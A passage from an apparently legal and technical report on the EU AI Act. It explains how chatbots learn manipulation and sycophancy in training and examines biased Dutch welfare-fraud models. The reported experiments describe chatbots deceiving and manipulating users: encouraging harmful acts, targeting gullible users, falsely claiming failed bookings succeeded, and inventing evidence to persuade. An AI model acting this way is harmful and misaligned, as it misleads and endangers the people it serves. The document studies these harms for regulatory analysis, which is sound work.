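| Where does each input come from, and why is it relevant, apart from any correlation? | Internet connection records in a check on benefits |
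| Which protected groups are more likely to meet each criterion, or several together? | Vocational students living near their parents, many of whom have a migration background |
| What evidence supports each criterion, and could the team still produce it in ten years? | "Common sense" and a comparison group that nobody can reconstruct |
| Has the team compared the system with random checks or another simple method? | No record that anyone considered an alternative |

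## Training: how a system learns to manipulate

A company can end up with a manipulative chatbot even if nobody there wrote a manipulative reply. The European Commission's Guidelines describe two ways this can happen (paragraphs 69 and 73). The training data may contain many examples of manipulation, which the model learns to imitate. Or manipulation and deception may raise the reward in reinforcement learning, so training makes them more frequent.

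Developers usually train a chatbot in several stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from example requests paired with good answers. Both stages work by imitation. Next usually comes preference training, which uses people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Some developers then add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

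### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

The Commission cites *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) on how systems learn from manipulative data. The paper is about manipulation that no designer intended, and it characterises manipulation by four criteria: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Micah Carroll, its joint lead author, also led the recommender experiment described earlier.

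A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would increase its reward in training or reduce its errors. A causal diagram linking the system's actions to its reward can help reveal such incentives. If a companion chatbot is rewarded for minutes of use, the diagram would show that its replies can make users more attached to it, which leads them to use it longer. A system may not act on an incentive, for example because it has had too little training. It can also manipulate without one by imitating manipulation in its training data, so Carroll and colleagues advise examining the whole training set-up, not only the objective.

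Even a system without a mind can have intent, in their sense, if its behaviour can be understood as the result of reasoning or planning about how to reach an objective. This definition is meant to separate a systematic pattern from an accident. One possible test is to change the situation and see whether the system adapts in a way that keeps its influence over the person.

Covertness is how unaware people are of the way the system is trying to change them. Harm is the hardest to measure, because it requires estimating how the person would have fared otherwise. People change even when nobody manipulates them, and many changes are good for them.

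These criteria only partly match the AI Act, which also covers techniques that people notice but cannot resist, and requires the harm to be significant. Incentive and intent are most useful for interpreting the phrase "purposefully manipulative". In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) apply incentive, intent and covertness to that phrase, and distinguish systematic manipulation from manipulation that happens by chance. That distinction fits the view that manipulation is "incidental", in the Guidelines' sense, only if it does not help the system reach its objective.

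### Imitating manipulative text

For each word in the training text, pre-training reduces the following quantity, known as the loss:

loss = −log p(next word | preceding text)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. The loss is calculated the same way whether or not the text is honest. If "Your account will be closed unless" is followed by "you act now" in a scam email, the model lowers its loss by learning to expect those words. In this way it learns how people put pressure on each other. Whether it pressures people in conversation depends on its later training and its instructions.

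The best evidence on imitation concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. Many researchers have blamed it mainly on preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), using three small open models whose developers had released a version from every stage of training. They tested whether each model gives up a correct answer when the user objects, sides with the user's stated opinions, and flatters users who ask for personal advice. The table averages their results over the three models.

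| Sycophantic responses (%) | After pre-training | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | 68 | 55 | 52 | 52 |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 72 | 85 | 89 | 93 |
| Flatters or avoids challenging the user | 47 | 78 | 79 | 78 |

Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training began. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest increase after preference training was in the model OLMo 3, whose rate of siding with users' opinions rose from 82% to 94% after a further stage of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

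The models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so larger commercial models could differ. Also, if a developer generates the example answers with an older chatbot, the new model may copy habits the older one acquired in preference training. Someone comparing the training stages would then attribute those habits to imitation.

Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of training data may contribute more to sycophancy than users' preferences do. If they are right, a provider couldn't easily excuse a flattering chatbot by saying that people like flattery.

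### From comparisons to a reward

In preference training, people see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices. Developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, the predicted chance is 50%; if A scores one point more, it is about 73%. The developers fit the scores to the recorded choices and then train the chatbot towards answers with high scores. They usually also penalise it for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Some methods learn from the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model.

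Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what happens when raters slightly prefer agreement. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Under ideal conditions, the trained chatbot gives an answer y to a request x with a probability proportional to:

p(y | x) × e^(β·r(x, y))

In this expression, p is the probability before this stage of training, and β measures how strongly the developers push for reward.

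Suppose a user states a false belief and the chatbot can either agree or correct her. In this invented example, the chatbot agrees 30% of the time before preference training, and raters choose the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons. Agreement then scores about 0.41 points more than correction. After training, the chatbot agrees 39% of the time if β is 1 and 76% if β is 5. If β is 10, the raters' mild preference leads it to agree 96% of the time.

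If the raters had preferred correction by the same margin, the same training would have made the chatbot less sycophantic. Training also can't amplify sycophancy if the chatbot never agrees with the mistake. But when training optimizes strongly for reward, a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high scores can make sycophancy more common even if corrections score higher on average.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement above correction, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The replies that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies increased sycophancy on those questions, with a larger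 increase when there were more replies to choose from, and reduced it on the rest.

This may help explain why preference training had such mixed effects in the experiment by Yang and colleagues. If reward models score agreement higher on some questions and correction higher on most, training can either raise or lower average sycophancy. A provider that looks only at the average could miss the topics on which its chatbot has become more sycophantic.

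### Ratings from the users themselves

Raters might prefer an agreeable answer to a true one because, for example, it seems kinder or they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect that this bias is strongest when the person who asked the question also judges the answers, though they haven't tested this.

Companies have good commercial reasons to use their users' ratings, which are free and plentiful. But users may approve of replies that aren't in their interest. People rate a reply before they know its consequences. They often can't see what the system did, such as whether it really made a booking. Some enjoy having a bad idea confirmed. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a well-known case of a sycophantic chatbot reaching the public.

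Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how far such training could go. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all their scenarios. Other language models played the users and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In each round, the researchers trained the chatbot towards replies with good ratings and away from those with bad ones, then collected new conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds:

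- In therapy conversations, users wanted support for something harmful, such as taking drugs or committing violence, and the chatbot learned to encourage them.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more of them went ahead.
- When a booking failed, the chatbot learned to claim that it had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip.
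- In political conversations, it learned to agree strongly with users, even when their views were extreme.

In these runs, every user rewarded harmful replies, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy scenario with only 2% of users rewarding such replies. These users' descriptions implied that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to single them out when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

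Suppose 98 of a chatbot's 100 users like honest advice and the other 2 like encouragement. Each user gives one point for a reply they like and none for a reply they dislike. The chatbot earns 98 points if it gives everyone honest advice and 2 if it encourages everyone. It earns 100 if it can tell the two groups apart and gives each user the kind of reply they like.

The researchers also had one of these trained models write out its reasoning before it replied. The model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misinterpreting the information it had about them. A reviewer looking for an openly stated plan to do harm would usually find none. However, the written reasoning may not reflect how the model actually arrives at a reply.

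The experiment shows that ordinary-looking ratings can produce targeted manipulation, and the result also held for Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. It doesn't show how often this happens in commercial products. The users were simulated, and the researchers call the feedback in the advice scenario unrealistic. They tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase further.

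### Training to sell, win votes and persuade

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) chose goals closer to everyday business. They had a small Qwen model from Alibaba and a small Llama model from Meta write sales pitches, campaign messages for US congressional candidates and social media posts about news articles. A simulated audience of 20 characters chose between pairs of messages, and the researchers trained each model on the preferred ones. Another AI model then checked the messages for problems. The table shows the results for a version of the training in which the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

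| Messages with a problem (%) | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Disinformation in campaign messages | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign messages | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

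Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material.

The paper's summary makes the effects sound larger than they were. It reports 188.6% more disinformation on social media, but that is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8%, and Llama's rate fell. For sales and elections, it pairs gains from one training run with harms from another. The gains were also modest. The trained models in the table won between 50.5% and 57.5% of contests against their untrained versions. When people read product descriptions by the Llama model and chose which product they would rather buy, they picked the trained version's in 520 of 925 cases (56%), so some of the advantage carried over to humans. The test did not measure whether the descriptions misled them.

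*Evolving Deception* (2026) similarly reports that AI agents competing in a simulated bidding contest moved towards deceptive strategies without being told to.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test on real people. Almost 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with 19 AI models set up to persuade them. The researchers compared two ways of making open models more persuasive. The first was to fine-tune the models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. The second used a reward model, trained on some 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the system generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the largest predicted change.

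| Change compared with no persuasion training (percentage points) | Opinion change | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not statistically significant) | +4.9 |
| Choosing replies with the reward model | +2.3 | −2.2 |

Imitation made the models more accurate but not clearly more persuasive, while selection by a reward model made them more persuasive but less accurate. For commercial models such as GPT-4.5, which their developers had already trained extensively, the reward model increased persuasion by only about 0.6 points. In the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

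The inaccuracy itself may not have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Persuasive models made many more factual claims, and the inaccuracy seems to have been a by-product.

A newer experiment, reported in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), had less reassuring results. It used records of historical criminal trials at London's Old Bailey. One model played a prosecutor, who was supposed to rely only on a fixed list of evidence, and another played a juror. The prosecutor was rewarded for how much it increased the juror's belief that the defendant should be convicted. With a juror who started at a 10% chance of conviction, the average increase rose over 100 training steps from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller of two prosecutor models, and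 from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger. Meanwhile, invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models also invented more claims when they played a house seller or a nutritionist.

In these trials, the strategies most closely associated with success included false information, misrepresentation and pressure on the juror to change its belief. Logical argument was also associated with success, but the reward didn't distinguish honest methods from dishonest ones. The results may differ from those of the British experiment because the juror was an AI model, which might be more easily impressed by invented evidence than people are. They may also differ because Wei and colleagues changed the model itself through reinforcement learning, while Hackenburg and colleagues only selected among a model's replies.

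Wei and colleagues also asked the prosecutor models whether their invented claims were true. As training went on, the claims became more obviously invented, but the models became worse at recognising this. Some of the false claims were therefore closer to errors than to lies.

### How the bans would apply

A learned technique can count as manipulative or deceptive under Article 5(1)(a), but the ban applies only if the technique also materially distorts a person's decision and is likely to cause significant harm. Most of these experiments provide evidence on only some of these conditions.

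If a company released the chatbots trained by Williams and colleagues, the one that gives advice would come closest to breaking the ban. It hid the drawbacks of dangerous behaviour from undecided users, and more of them went ahead as a result. The therapy chatbot is a harder case because its users already wanted to do something harmful. The company could argue that they would have done it anyway, and an authority would need evidence that the chatbot's encouragement changed what they did. The booking assistant plainly deceives people, but a missed trip is rarely significant harm, so consumer law would fit better.

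The same is true of most misleading sales pitches. The European Commission's concept of impaired decision-making includes the forming of opinions, so it can apply to political persuasion, but a change of a few points on an opinion scale is not in itself a significant harm.

Targeting a small minority wouldn't protect a company, since the authority may assess the effect on specific individuals where an average would be misleading. The authority would probably have to use point (a), though, because point (b) covers gullibility and dependence on a chatbot only when they result from a person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation.

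Whether a model's false claim was a lie or an error has limited importance in law, because a technique can be deceptive by its effect alone. Paragraph 73 of the Guidelines expressly covers deception that a system learns because deceiving improves its performance. If a provider's reward made the model invent claims several times more often, the provider would find it hard to call those inventions incidental errors.

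Krook argues that a system's incentive to manipulate can come from its designer's decisions, even if nobody wanted the result. The experiments strengthen this argument because they are evidence of what a provider should have foreseen. A company that now trains a companion chatbot on its users' thumbs-up ratings can hardly say that nobody could have predicted manipulation. But an experiment on another model doesn't prove that this company's chatbot manipulates anyone, so an authority would need evidence about the product itself.

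### Countermeasures during training

Whether the provider took suitable precautions also matters under the Guidelines. Carroll and colleagues suggest removing the incentive to manipulate, for example by heavily penalising influence on the user or by restricting what the system can do to people. Alternatively, developers can train a system as if its outputs had no effect on certain things, such as the user's mood, so that training does not reward it for changing them.

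To counter sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the chatbot agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement. In the invented example above, it would be about 0.41 points, equal to the advantage agreement had, and the chatbot would keep agreeing 30% of the time. Their result is only theoretical, but they cite an earlier experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The method depends on reliably detecting agreement, which is difficult when a reply only implies it. And if most sycophancy is already present before preference training, as Yang and colleagues found, the penalty would not reduce that part.

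Developers can also work on the earlier stages. Yang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity linked to sycophancy in each of their three models and measured how strongly different training datasets activated it. In every model, the four datasets that activated it most strongly came from supervised fine-tuning. Developers can inspect such data first, although the result doesn't prove that those datasets caused the sycophancy.

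Another approach is consistency training. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), developers ask a model the same question twice, once neutrally and once with a remark such as "I like answer A", then train it to respond to the second version as it did to the first. The developers use fresh answers from the model itself, because answers from an older, weaker model could make it less capable. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) develops the idea further. Both papers measure sycophancy with multiple-choice questions, where it is easy to see whether the user's remark changed the answer. A neutral version is harder to define when somebody asks for comfort after a bereavement, since a good reply should depend on what the person has said about themselves.

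General safety measures did not reliably prevent manipulation learned from user ratings. Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training data, but even when these made up 75% of it, the harmful behaviour decreased only a little. The chatbot scored better on safety tests, which could give its developers false confidence. The researchers also used another AI model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking scenario the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of travelling instead, which is harder to detect.

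Wei and colleagues found that combining several measures balanced persuasion and honesty better than any single measure. They told the prosecutor models which strategies were acceptable, trained them on a small number of honest examples, and reduced their reward when they used dishonest methods. This combination brought the small models to about the level of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 on this task. Training the models to recognise invented claims did not, on its own, reliably make them more honest.

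## Training: how a system learns to discriminate

A system that scores people usually learns from examples, each of which describes one person and has a label such as "fraud" or "no fraud". Training adjusts the model until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. If the labels are wrong more often for one group, or the examples include too few people from another, the model will reproduce the error when it scores new people.

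Developers often call all of this "biased data". In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) consider the phrase too broad to be useful, and illustrate why with a story about two engineers. One notices that her smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces, so she collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. Her colleague's hiring model rates women as less suitable than men. He also collects more examples of women, but this doesn't help, because his labels are ratings that people gave to candidates, and the new ratings are as skewed as the old ones.

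Four of their six sources of harm matter most here. Measurement bias arises when a label or input is a poor stand-in for what the developer wants to know, and a worse one for some groups. Representation bias means the data contain too few examples of some people. Aggregation bias comes from fitting one model to groups that follow different patterns. Historical bias can remain even when the data are complete and accurate, because the world they describe is unequal.

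### Labels that depend on who was checked

Suppose two groups, A and B, each have 10,000 benefit claimants, and 5% of each group commit fraud. Inspectors checked 1,000 people in A and 3,000 in B, choosing at random within each group. The agency now trains a model on its records and labels everyone it never checked as honest.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who commit fraud | 500 | 500 |
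| People checked | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Frauds found | 50 | 150 |
| Frauds missed and labelled honest | 450 | 350 |
| Fraud rate in the records, counting everyone | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Fraud rate among people checked | 5% | 5% |

A model trained on these records rates B as three times as risky as A, although the groups are equal. The recorded rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of people checked, so the difference comes entirely from the inspectors' choices:

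A: 5% × 0.1 = 0.5%  B: 5% × 0.3 = 1.5%

Suresh and Guttag give a similar example, in which supervisors watch one group of factory workers more closely and so record more of its mistakes. More data would not help, because these errors all make the same group look worse, whereas random errors in the labels tend to cancel out in a large dataset.

In the invented case, the agency can easily remove the error by training the model only on the people it checked, among whom the rate is 5% in both groups. This works because the inspectors chose people at random within each group.

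In practice they rarely do. Suppose they had instead picked the 3,000 people in B by following up tips, and 300 of them had committed fraud. The other 200 frauds in B would be among the 7,000 people nobody checked. The true rate in B would still be 5%, but the rate among those checked would be 10%, and a model trained only on checked cases would rate B as twice as risky as A.

Statisticians can sometimes correct for this by giving more weight to people who were less likely to be checked. With random checks, each fraud found in A would count ten times and each one in B three and a third times, which gives 500 for both groups. But an agency can only calculate these weights if it knows how likely each person was to be checked, and nobody knows that when an inspector picks people on a hunch. Weighting also can't correct for people who had no chance of being checked.

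The result of a check can also be unreliable. Inspectors may find more by searching a home than by reading a bank statement, so if they search one group's homes more often, that group will seem less honest.

### Proxies that remain

A developer might try to solve the problem by deleting each person's group from the data. Suppose the agency in the example does this but keeps each claimant's district. One district has 80% of group B and 20% of group A, and everyone else lives in the other. If the agency again counts everyone it didn't check as honest, the recorded fraud rate is 1.3% in the first district and 0.7% in the second.

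With the group deleted, a model given only the district would give B an average score about 1.4 times as high as A's, down from three times. But agencies usually act on the highest scores. If this one checks everybody in the higher-scoring district, it will check 80% of B and 20% of A, a ratio of four to one.

Amsterdam found a similar problem in a model for selecting welfare applications to investigate. None of the model's 15 inputs referred explicitly to gender, racial background or other characteristics that discrimination law protects. According to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, the city's original model nevertheless flagged 53% of non-Dutch applicants and 35% of Dutch ones.

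This gap doesn't prove that the model was wrong about non-Dutch applicants. When it flagged them, it was mistaken in 33% of cases, compared with 40% for Dutch applicants. However, among applicants who had done nothing wrong, it flagged 44% of those who were non-Dutch and 26% of those who were Dutch. Which figure matters most depends on the fairness measure chosen. All the figures rely on officials' judgements about which applications deserved investigation, and the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation.

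### Small groups and different patterns

A model makes more mistakes about people it has few examples of. Suresh and Guttag point out that this can happen even when the sample matches the population, because a group that makes up 5% of the population will provide only 5% of the examples. Sampling can reduce a group's share further. Data collected through a smartphone app, for instance, will underrepresent older and poorer people.

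A developer who looks only at overall accuracy can easily miss the problem. Suresh and Guttag discuss a set of test images for facial analysis in which 4.4% showed darker-skinned women. A program that failed on every one of those images could still have reached 95.6% accuracy.

Having enough examples of every group doesn't always help, because the same input can mean different things for different people. Doctors use a blood measure called HbA1c to diagnose and monitor diabetes, and studies suggest that its levels differ in complex ways by ethnicity and gender. A single model may therefore suit no group well, even if the training data represents all groups equally. Deleting ethnicity and gender from the data can then make predictions less accurate for the patients the developer wanted to protect.

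### The Dutch childcare benefits model

The Dutch tax authorities used what Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls a risk classification model to score childcare benefit applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. One of its inputs was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", so the model used nationality directly rather than through a proxy. Amnesty concluded that people without Dutch nationality received higher risk scores, according to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021).

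Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that tens of thousands of parents and caregivers, mostly from low-income families, were falsely accused of fraud, and that ethnic minorities were disproportionately affected.

The Dutch data protection authority concluded that the tax office should have deleted its records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities in 2014, but the office still held them for more than 1.4 million people in May 2018 (NL Times, *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality*, 2020). The office had also used nationality data to fight organised fraud and to classify applications automatically in its risk system. According to Enforcement Tracker, a database of data protection fines, the authority considered the data unnecessary for any of these purposes. It fined the finance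 minister €2.75 million.

Enforcement Tracker describes the risk system's nationality input as dual nationality, while Amnesty describes it as whether a person had Dutch citizenship. If Amnesty is right, the model would have counted a parent with both Dutch and Turkish passports as Dutch, but the tax office's other uses of nationality data could still have harmed that parent.

The model's share of the harm is also uncertain. Lighthouse Reports describes it as one of several methods of selecting parents for investigation, and considers the extent of its role unclear. Tax office staff also had instructions to treat nationality and appearance as signs of fraud. An internal investigation had revealed these instructions by the time the data protection authority fined the office for a separate fraud blacklist, according to WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022).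 If earlier checks followed instructions like these, a model trained on their results could have learned the same prejudice even without the citizenship question.

The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in early 2021, and the tax authorities abandoned the model. The case is strong evidence that officials put a discriminatory input into a risk model, but weaker evidence of how much that input affected each family's outcome.

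### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Much more is known about how Rotterdam's model worked, because the city gave Lighthouse Reports the model and the code used to build it. The city also accidentally disclosed training data in the source code of a web page meant to contain only charts.

Rotterdam has about 30,000 welfare recipients. From 2017 to 2021, it chose whom to investigate partly with a model built with the consultancy Accenture, alongside random checks and investigations on particular themes. The model gave each recipient a score between 0 and 1, and the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people a year on average. Some only had to show documents, while others received home visits in which investigators reportedly went through their laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors led to benefit cuts, large repayment demands and sometimes the loss of all benefits.

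The model used 315 variables, including age, gender, neighbourhood, relationships, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. It consisted of 500 decision trees. Each tree used up to nine questions about a person, such as whether the person was a woman, and each new tree was trained to correct the mistakes of the earlier ones.

The city trained the model on 12,707 past investigations, according to PS News (2023), an Australian news site. It therefore didn't label unchecked people as honest, but it still had the other problems with labels. The city had picked some of the people at random, but had investigated others because of anonymous tips or because they belonged to a group it was checking, such as young men on welfare in a particular neighbourhood. About half the people in the data were labelled "fraud", whereas random checks had found some irregularity in only about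 21% of cases. The label also covered honest mistakes, so the model couldn't learn to tell cheating from confusion about the rules.

The dataset included only 52 people under 27, whereas a representative one would have had about 880. Yet age influenced the score more than any other variable, and being young raised a person's risk score. For a fraud rate of around 21%, a random sample of 52 people would give a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, compared with about 3 points for a sample of 880.

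Lighthouse Reports measured disparities by comparing groups in the real records. It also made two copies of the records, identical except for one or more chosen characteristics, such as gender, and had the model score both. It counted people as flagged if they scored above the cut-off for the top 10% of scores in the training data.

| Comparison | Method | How many times as likely to be flagged |
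|---|---|---|
| People with financial difficulties and people without | Real records | More than 2 |
| Women and men | Altered copies | 1.25 |
| People with poor Dutch and people with good Dutch | Altered copies | 2.2 |
| Mothers in financial difficulty and men with the opposite characteristics | Altered copies | Almost 3 |
| Migrant mothers and single Dutch men | Altered copies | More than 5 |

Language was the strongest proxy for ethnicity that the journalists found, and about 20 variables measured some aspect of it. According to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, selecting people as high-risk because of their language is indirect discrimination based on origin. But the pattern varied between minorities, and Turkish speakers were flagged less often than average.

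The two methods sometimes gave different results. Parents appeared among the flagged people about 1.7 times as often as expected from their share of the records. When the journalists changed only whether people had a child, the figure fell to 1.09. Most of the disparity therefore came from other variables that correlate with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship.

Lighthouse Reports did not have the fraud labels, so it couldn't test whether the groups with higher scores had broken the rules more often. Some of the altered records may also describe very rare kinds of people, such as a 60-year-old with a small child. The experiment shows how the model scored different people, but not how much of the difference was justified.

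The model is harder to defend because it performed poorly. It was only 50% better than random selection at finding fraud, according to the city's own evaluation. If random checks found irregularities in 21 of 100 cases, the model would have found them in about 32, so most of the people it selected would have done nothing wrong.

The city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, criticised the system in its 2021 report *Gekleurde technologie*. According to the report, low literacy served as a proxy that could lead to biased results, and the city had not taken enough precautions. People also could not understand what part the algorithm had played in their selection. The city accepted all six recommendations.

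Rotterdam suspended the model in mid-2021. The model's code included a test for whether it flagged too many people of a certain gender, age, district or relationship status, but the city confirmed that it had not used the test. The city says that similar internal assessments later revealed bias, and that it couldn't eliminate this bias even after changing the selection of variables four times. It also came to regard the Dutch-language variables as an unacceptable proxy for a migrant background. A later audit of the city's algorithms was considerably milder, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI (deel 2)*.

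### Amsterdam's attempt to correct its data

Amsterdam tried harder than Rotterdam to make its model fair. Before relying on it, the city had the model score past applications and asked experts to review those it flagged. The model wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, a larger bias than the city had found in its caseworkers' decisions.

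The city responded by changing how much each training example counted. Among applications that deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those from Western nationals and less to those from non-Western nationals. Among the remaining applications, it did the opposite. After retraining, the two groups had almost the same share of wrongly flagged applicants, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants had grown.

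From June to August 2023, Amsterdam tested the corrected model on all new applications. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations without being noticeably better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city abandoned the model that November.

Lighthouse Reports traces the excess of investigations to the training data. Officials had considered more than half of the training examples worth investigating, compared with about 7% of applicants in ordinary practice, so the cut-off for flagging people was probably too low. The reversed bias is harder to explain. The case suggests that even when a developer takes the problem seriously, a correction that works on old data may not work on new applicants.

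### Language models that assess applicants

Employers and public bodies can also ask a general-purpose language model to rank CVs or judge whether someone qualifies for a benefit. They may not need to train anything, so they may have no training labels of their own to inspect. But the model has already learned whatever its enormous body of training text implies about who is competent or honest.

Meding (2025) explains in *It's complicated*, a study of fairness and the AI Act, why fairness is harder to assess in language models than in traditional scoring models. Developers usually don't know what people will use a language model for, and the same model may provide cookie recipes and help with coding. Some researchers apply the usual fairness measures when a model chooses between fixed categories, such as "invite" and "reject". Others have argued that language models cannot produce fair outcomes.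 That conclusion seems too strong for a narrow task, where one can compare results for different groups, but a good result on one task is weak evidence of fairness on another.

Proxies are also harder to remove from a CV than from a table of 315 variables. An employer can delete an applicant's name, but her university, her voluntary work and a year's gap in employment may still reveal her age, sex or religion. The employer could test for this as Lighthouse Reports tested Rotterdam's model, by submitting a CV twice with one detail changed.

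Testing one characteristic at a time may not be enough. Meding notes that a model can disadvantage only people with a particular combination of two characteristics, for example older women but not older men or younger women. It is unclear whether EU law recognises this as a distinct form of discrimination, so a rejected applicant might have good evidence of unequal treatment but no clear legal category for it.

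If an employer goes further and fine-tunes a language model on its own past hiring decisions, the labels create the same problem the second engineer had. The model learns which applicants managers liked, and these may not be the ones who would have done the job well. Meding points out that even direct discrimination does not require intent, so the employer could be liable without meaning to favour anyone.

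### When a biased system becomes a banned one

The childcare and Rotterdam models were out of use before the AI Act became law, so it could not have applied to them, but they are useful for testing where the limits of Article 5 lie.

If Rotterdam used the same model today, an authority would probably start with the ban on social scoring. The model was trained, unlike the points system that DUO used for student grants, so it very likely counts as an AI system. Some of its variables, such as how many days someone had been in financial difficulty, also covered a period of time. The extra investigations would count as unfavourable treatment.

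The authority would then have to examine the data. Rotterdam could argue that its welfare department had collected much of it, so the data did not come from an unrelated context. This argument would be reasonable for changes of address, which can affect how much benefit someone should receive, but much weaker for comments on people's appearance. Rotterdam's system also gave people higher scores for addiction, and the Commission rejects the use of addiction data in its labour agency example. Even if the context was related, the authority could find the treatment unjustified.

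Whether treatment is disproportionate depends on what happens to people after they are flagged. A request for a bank statement is a modest burden. The consequences are much heavier in the European Commission's example of a child-benefit system it considers banned, which is based partly on the childcare scandal. That system profiles families by low income, dual nationality and social behaviour, and sorts suspects into categories such as "deliberate intent/gross negligence". Many then lose their benefits, have to repay what they received, and can't use the standard arrangements for paying off debts. In Rotterdam, officials decided on sanctions only after an investigation, so the city could argue that the sanctions resulted from the investigation and not from the score.

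The ban on predicting crime solely from profiling often won't cover welfare fraud systems, because predicting administrative irregularities normally falls outside it, even if the checks later uncover evidence of a crime. Rotterdam's training label included honest mistakes, which suggests the system had an administrative purpose. A system trained only on fraud convictions would be much closer to the ban, particularly if it relied on nationality, family and address, and no facts linked the person to an offence.

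If Rotterdam had kept using the model after discovering the bias, paragraph 110 of the Guidelines would have been as hard to apply as it is to the lender described earlier, because the model did not distort recipients' own behaviour. The city's knowledge of the bias would still matter under the ban on social scoring, since it could hardly justify unfavourable treatment that it had traced to bias through its own tests.

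The same reasoning applies to hiring. A language model that ranks applicants by their CVs is normally a high-risk system rather than a banned one, even if it favours men. But if the employer also gave it several years of each applicant's private social media posts, and it rejected people because of their friends or holidays, the employer would probably be breaking the ban on social scoring, whether or not the model treated men and women equally. The score would be using behaviour over time, from a context unrelated to the job, to deny people work.

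## Deployment: prompts, interfaces and new uses

An employer can start feeding applicants' private posts into a lawful CV-ranking model without changing the model. A company that deploys a chatbot usually controls its written instructions, the character it plays, the personal data it can see, and the app or website around it. Any of these can make an acceptable model part of a banned practice.

Such changes count as "use" under Article 5. The European Commission interprets "use" to include misuse that the provider could not foresee or that its terms of use forbid (Guidelines, paragraph 14). The Commission also expects deployers not to bypass the provider's built-in safeguards.

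### Written instructions

Before each conversation, most chatbots process a system prompt, a text that users normally can't see. Writing one takes minutes and requires no training data, so it is the easiest way to change how a chatbot treats people.

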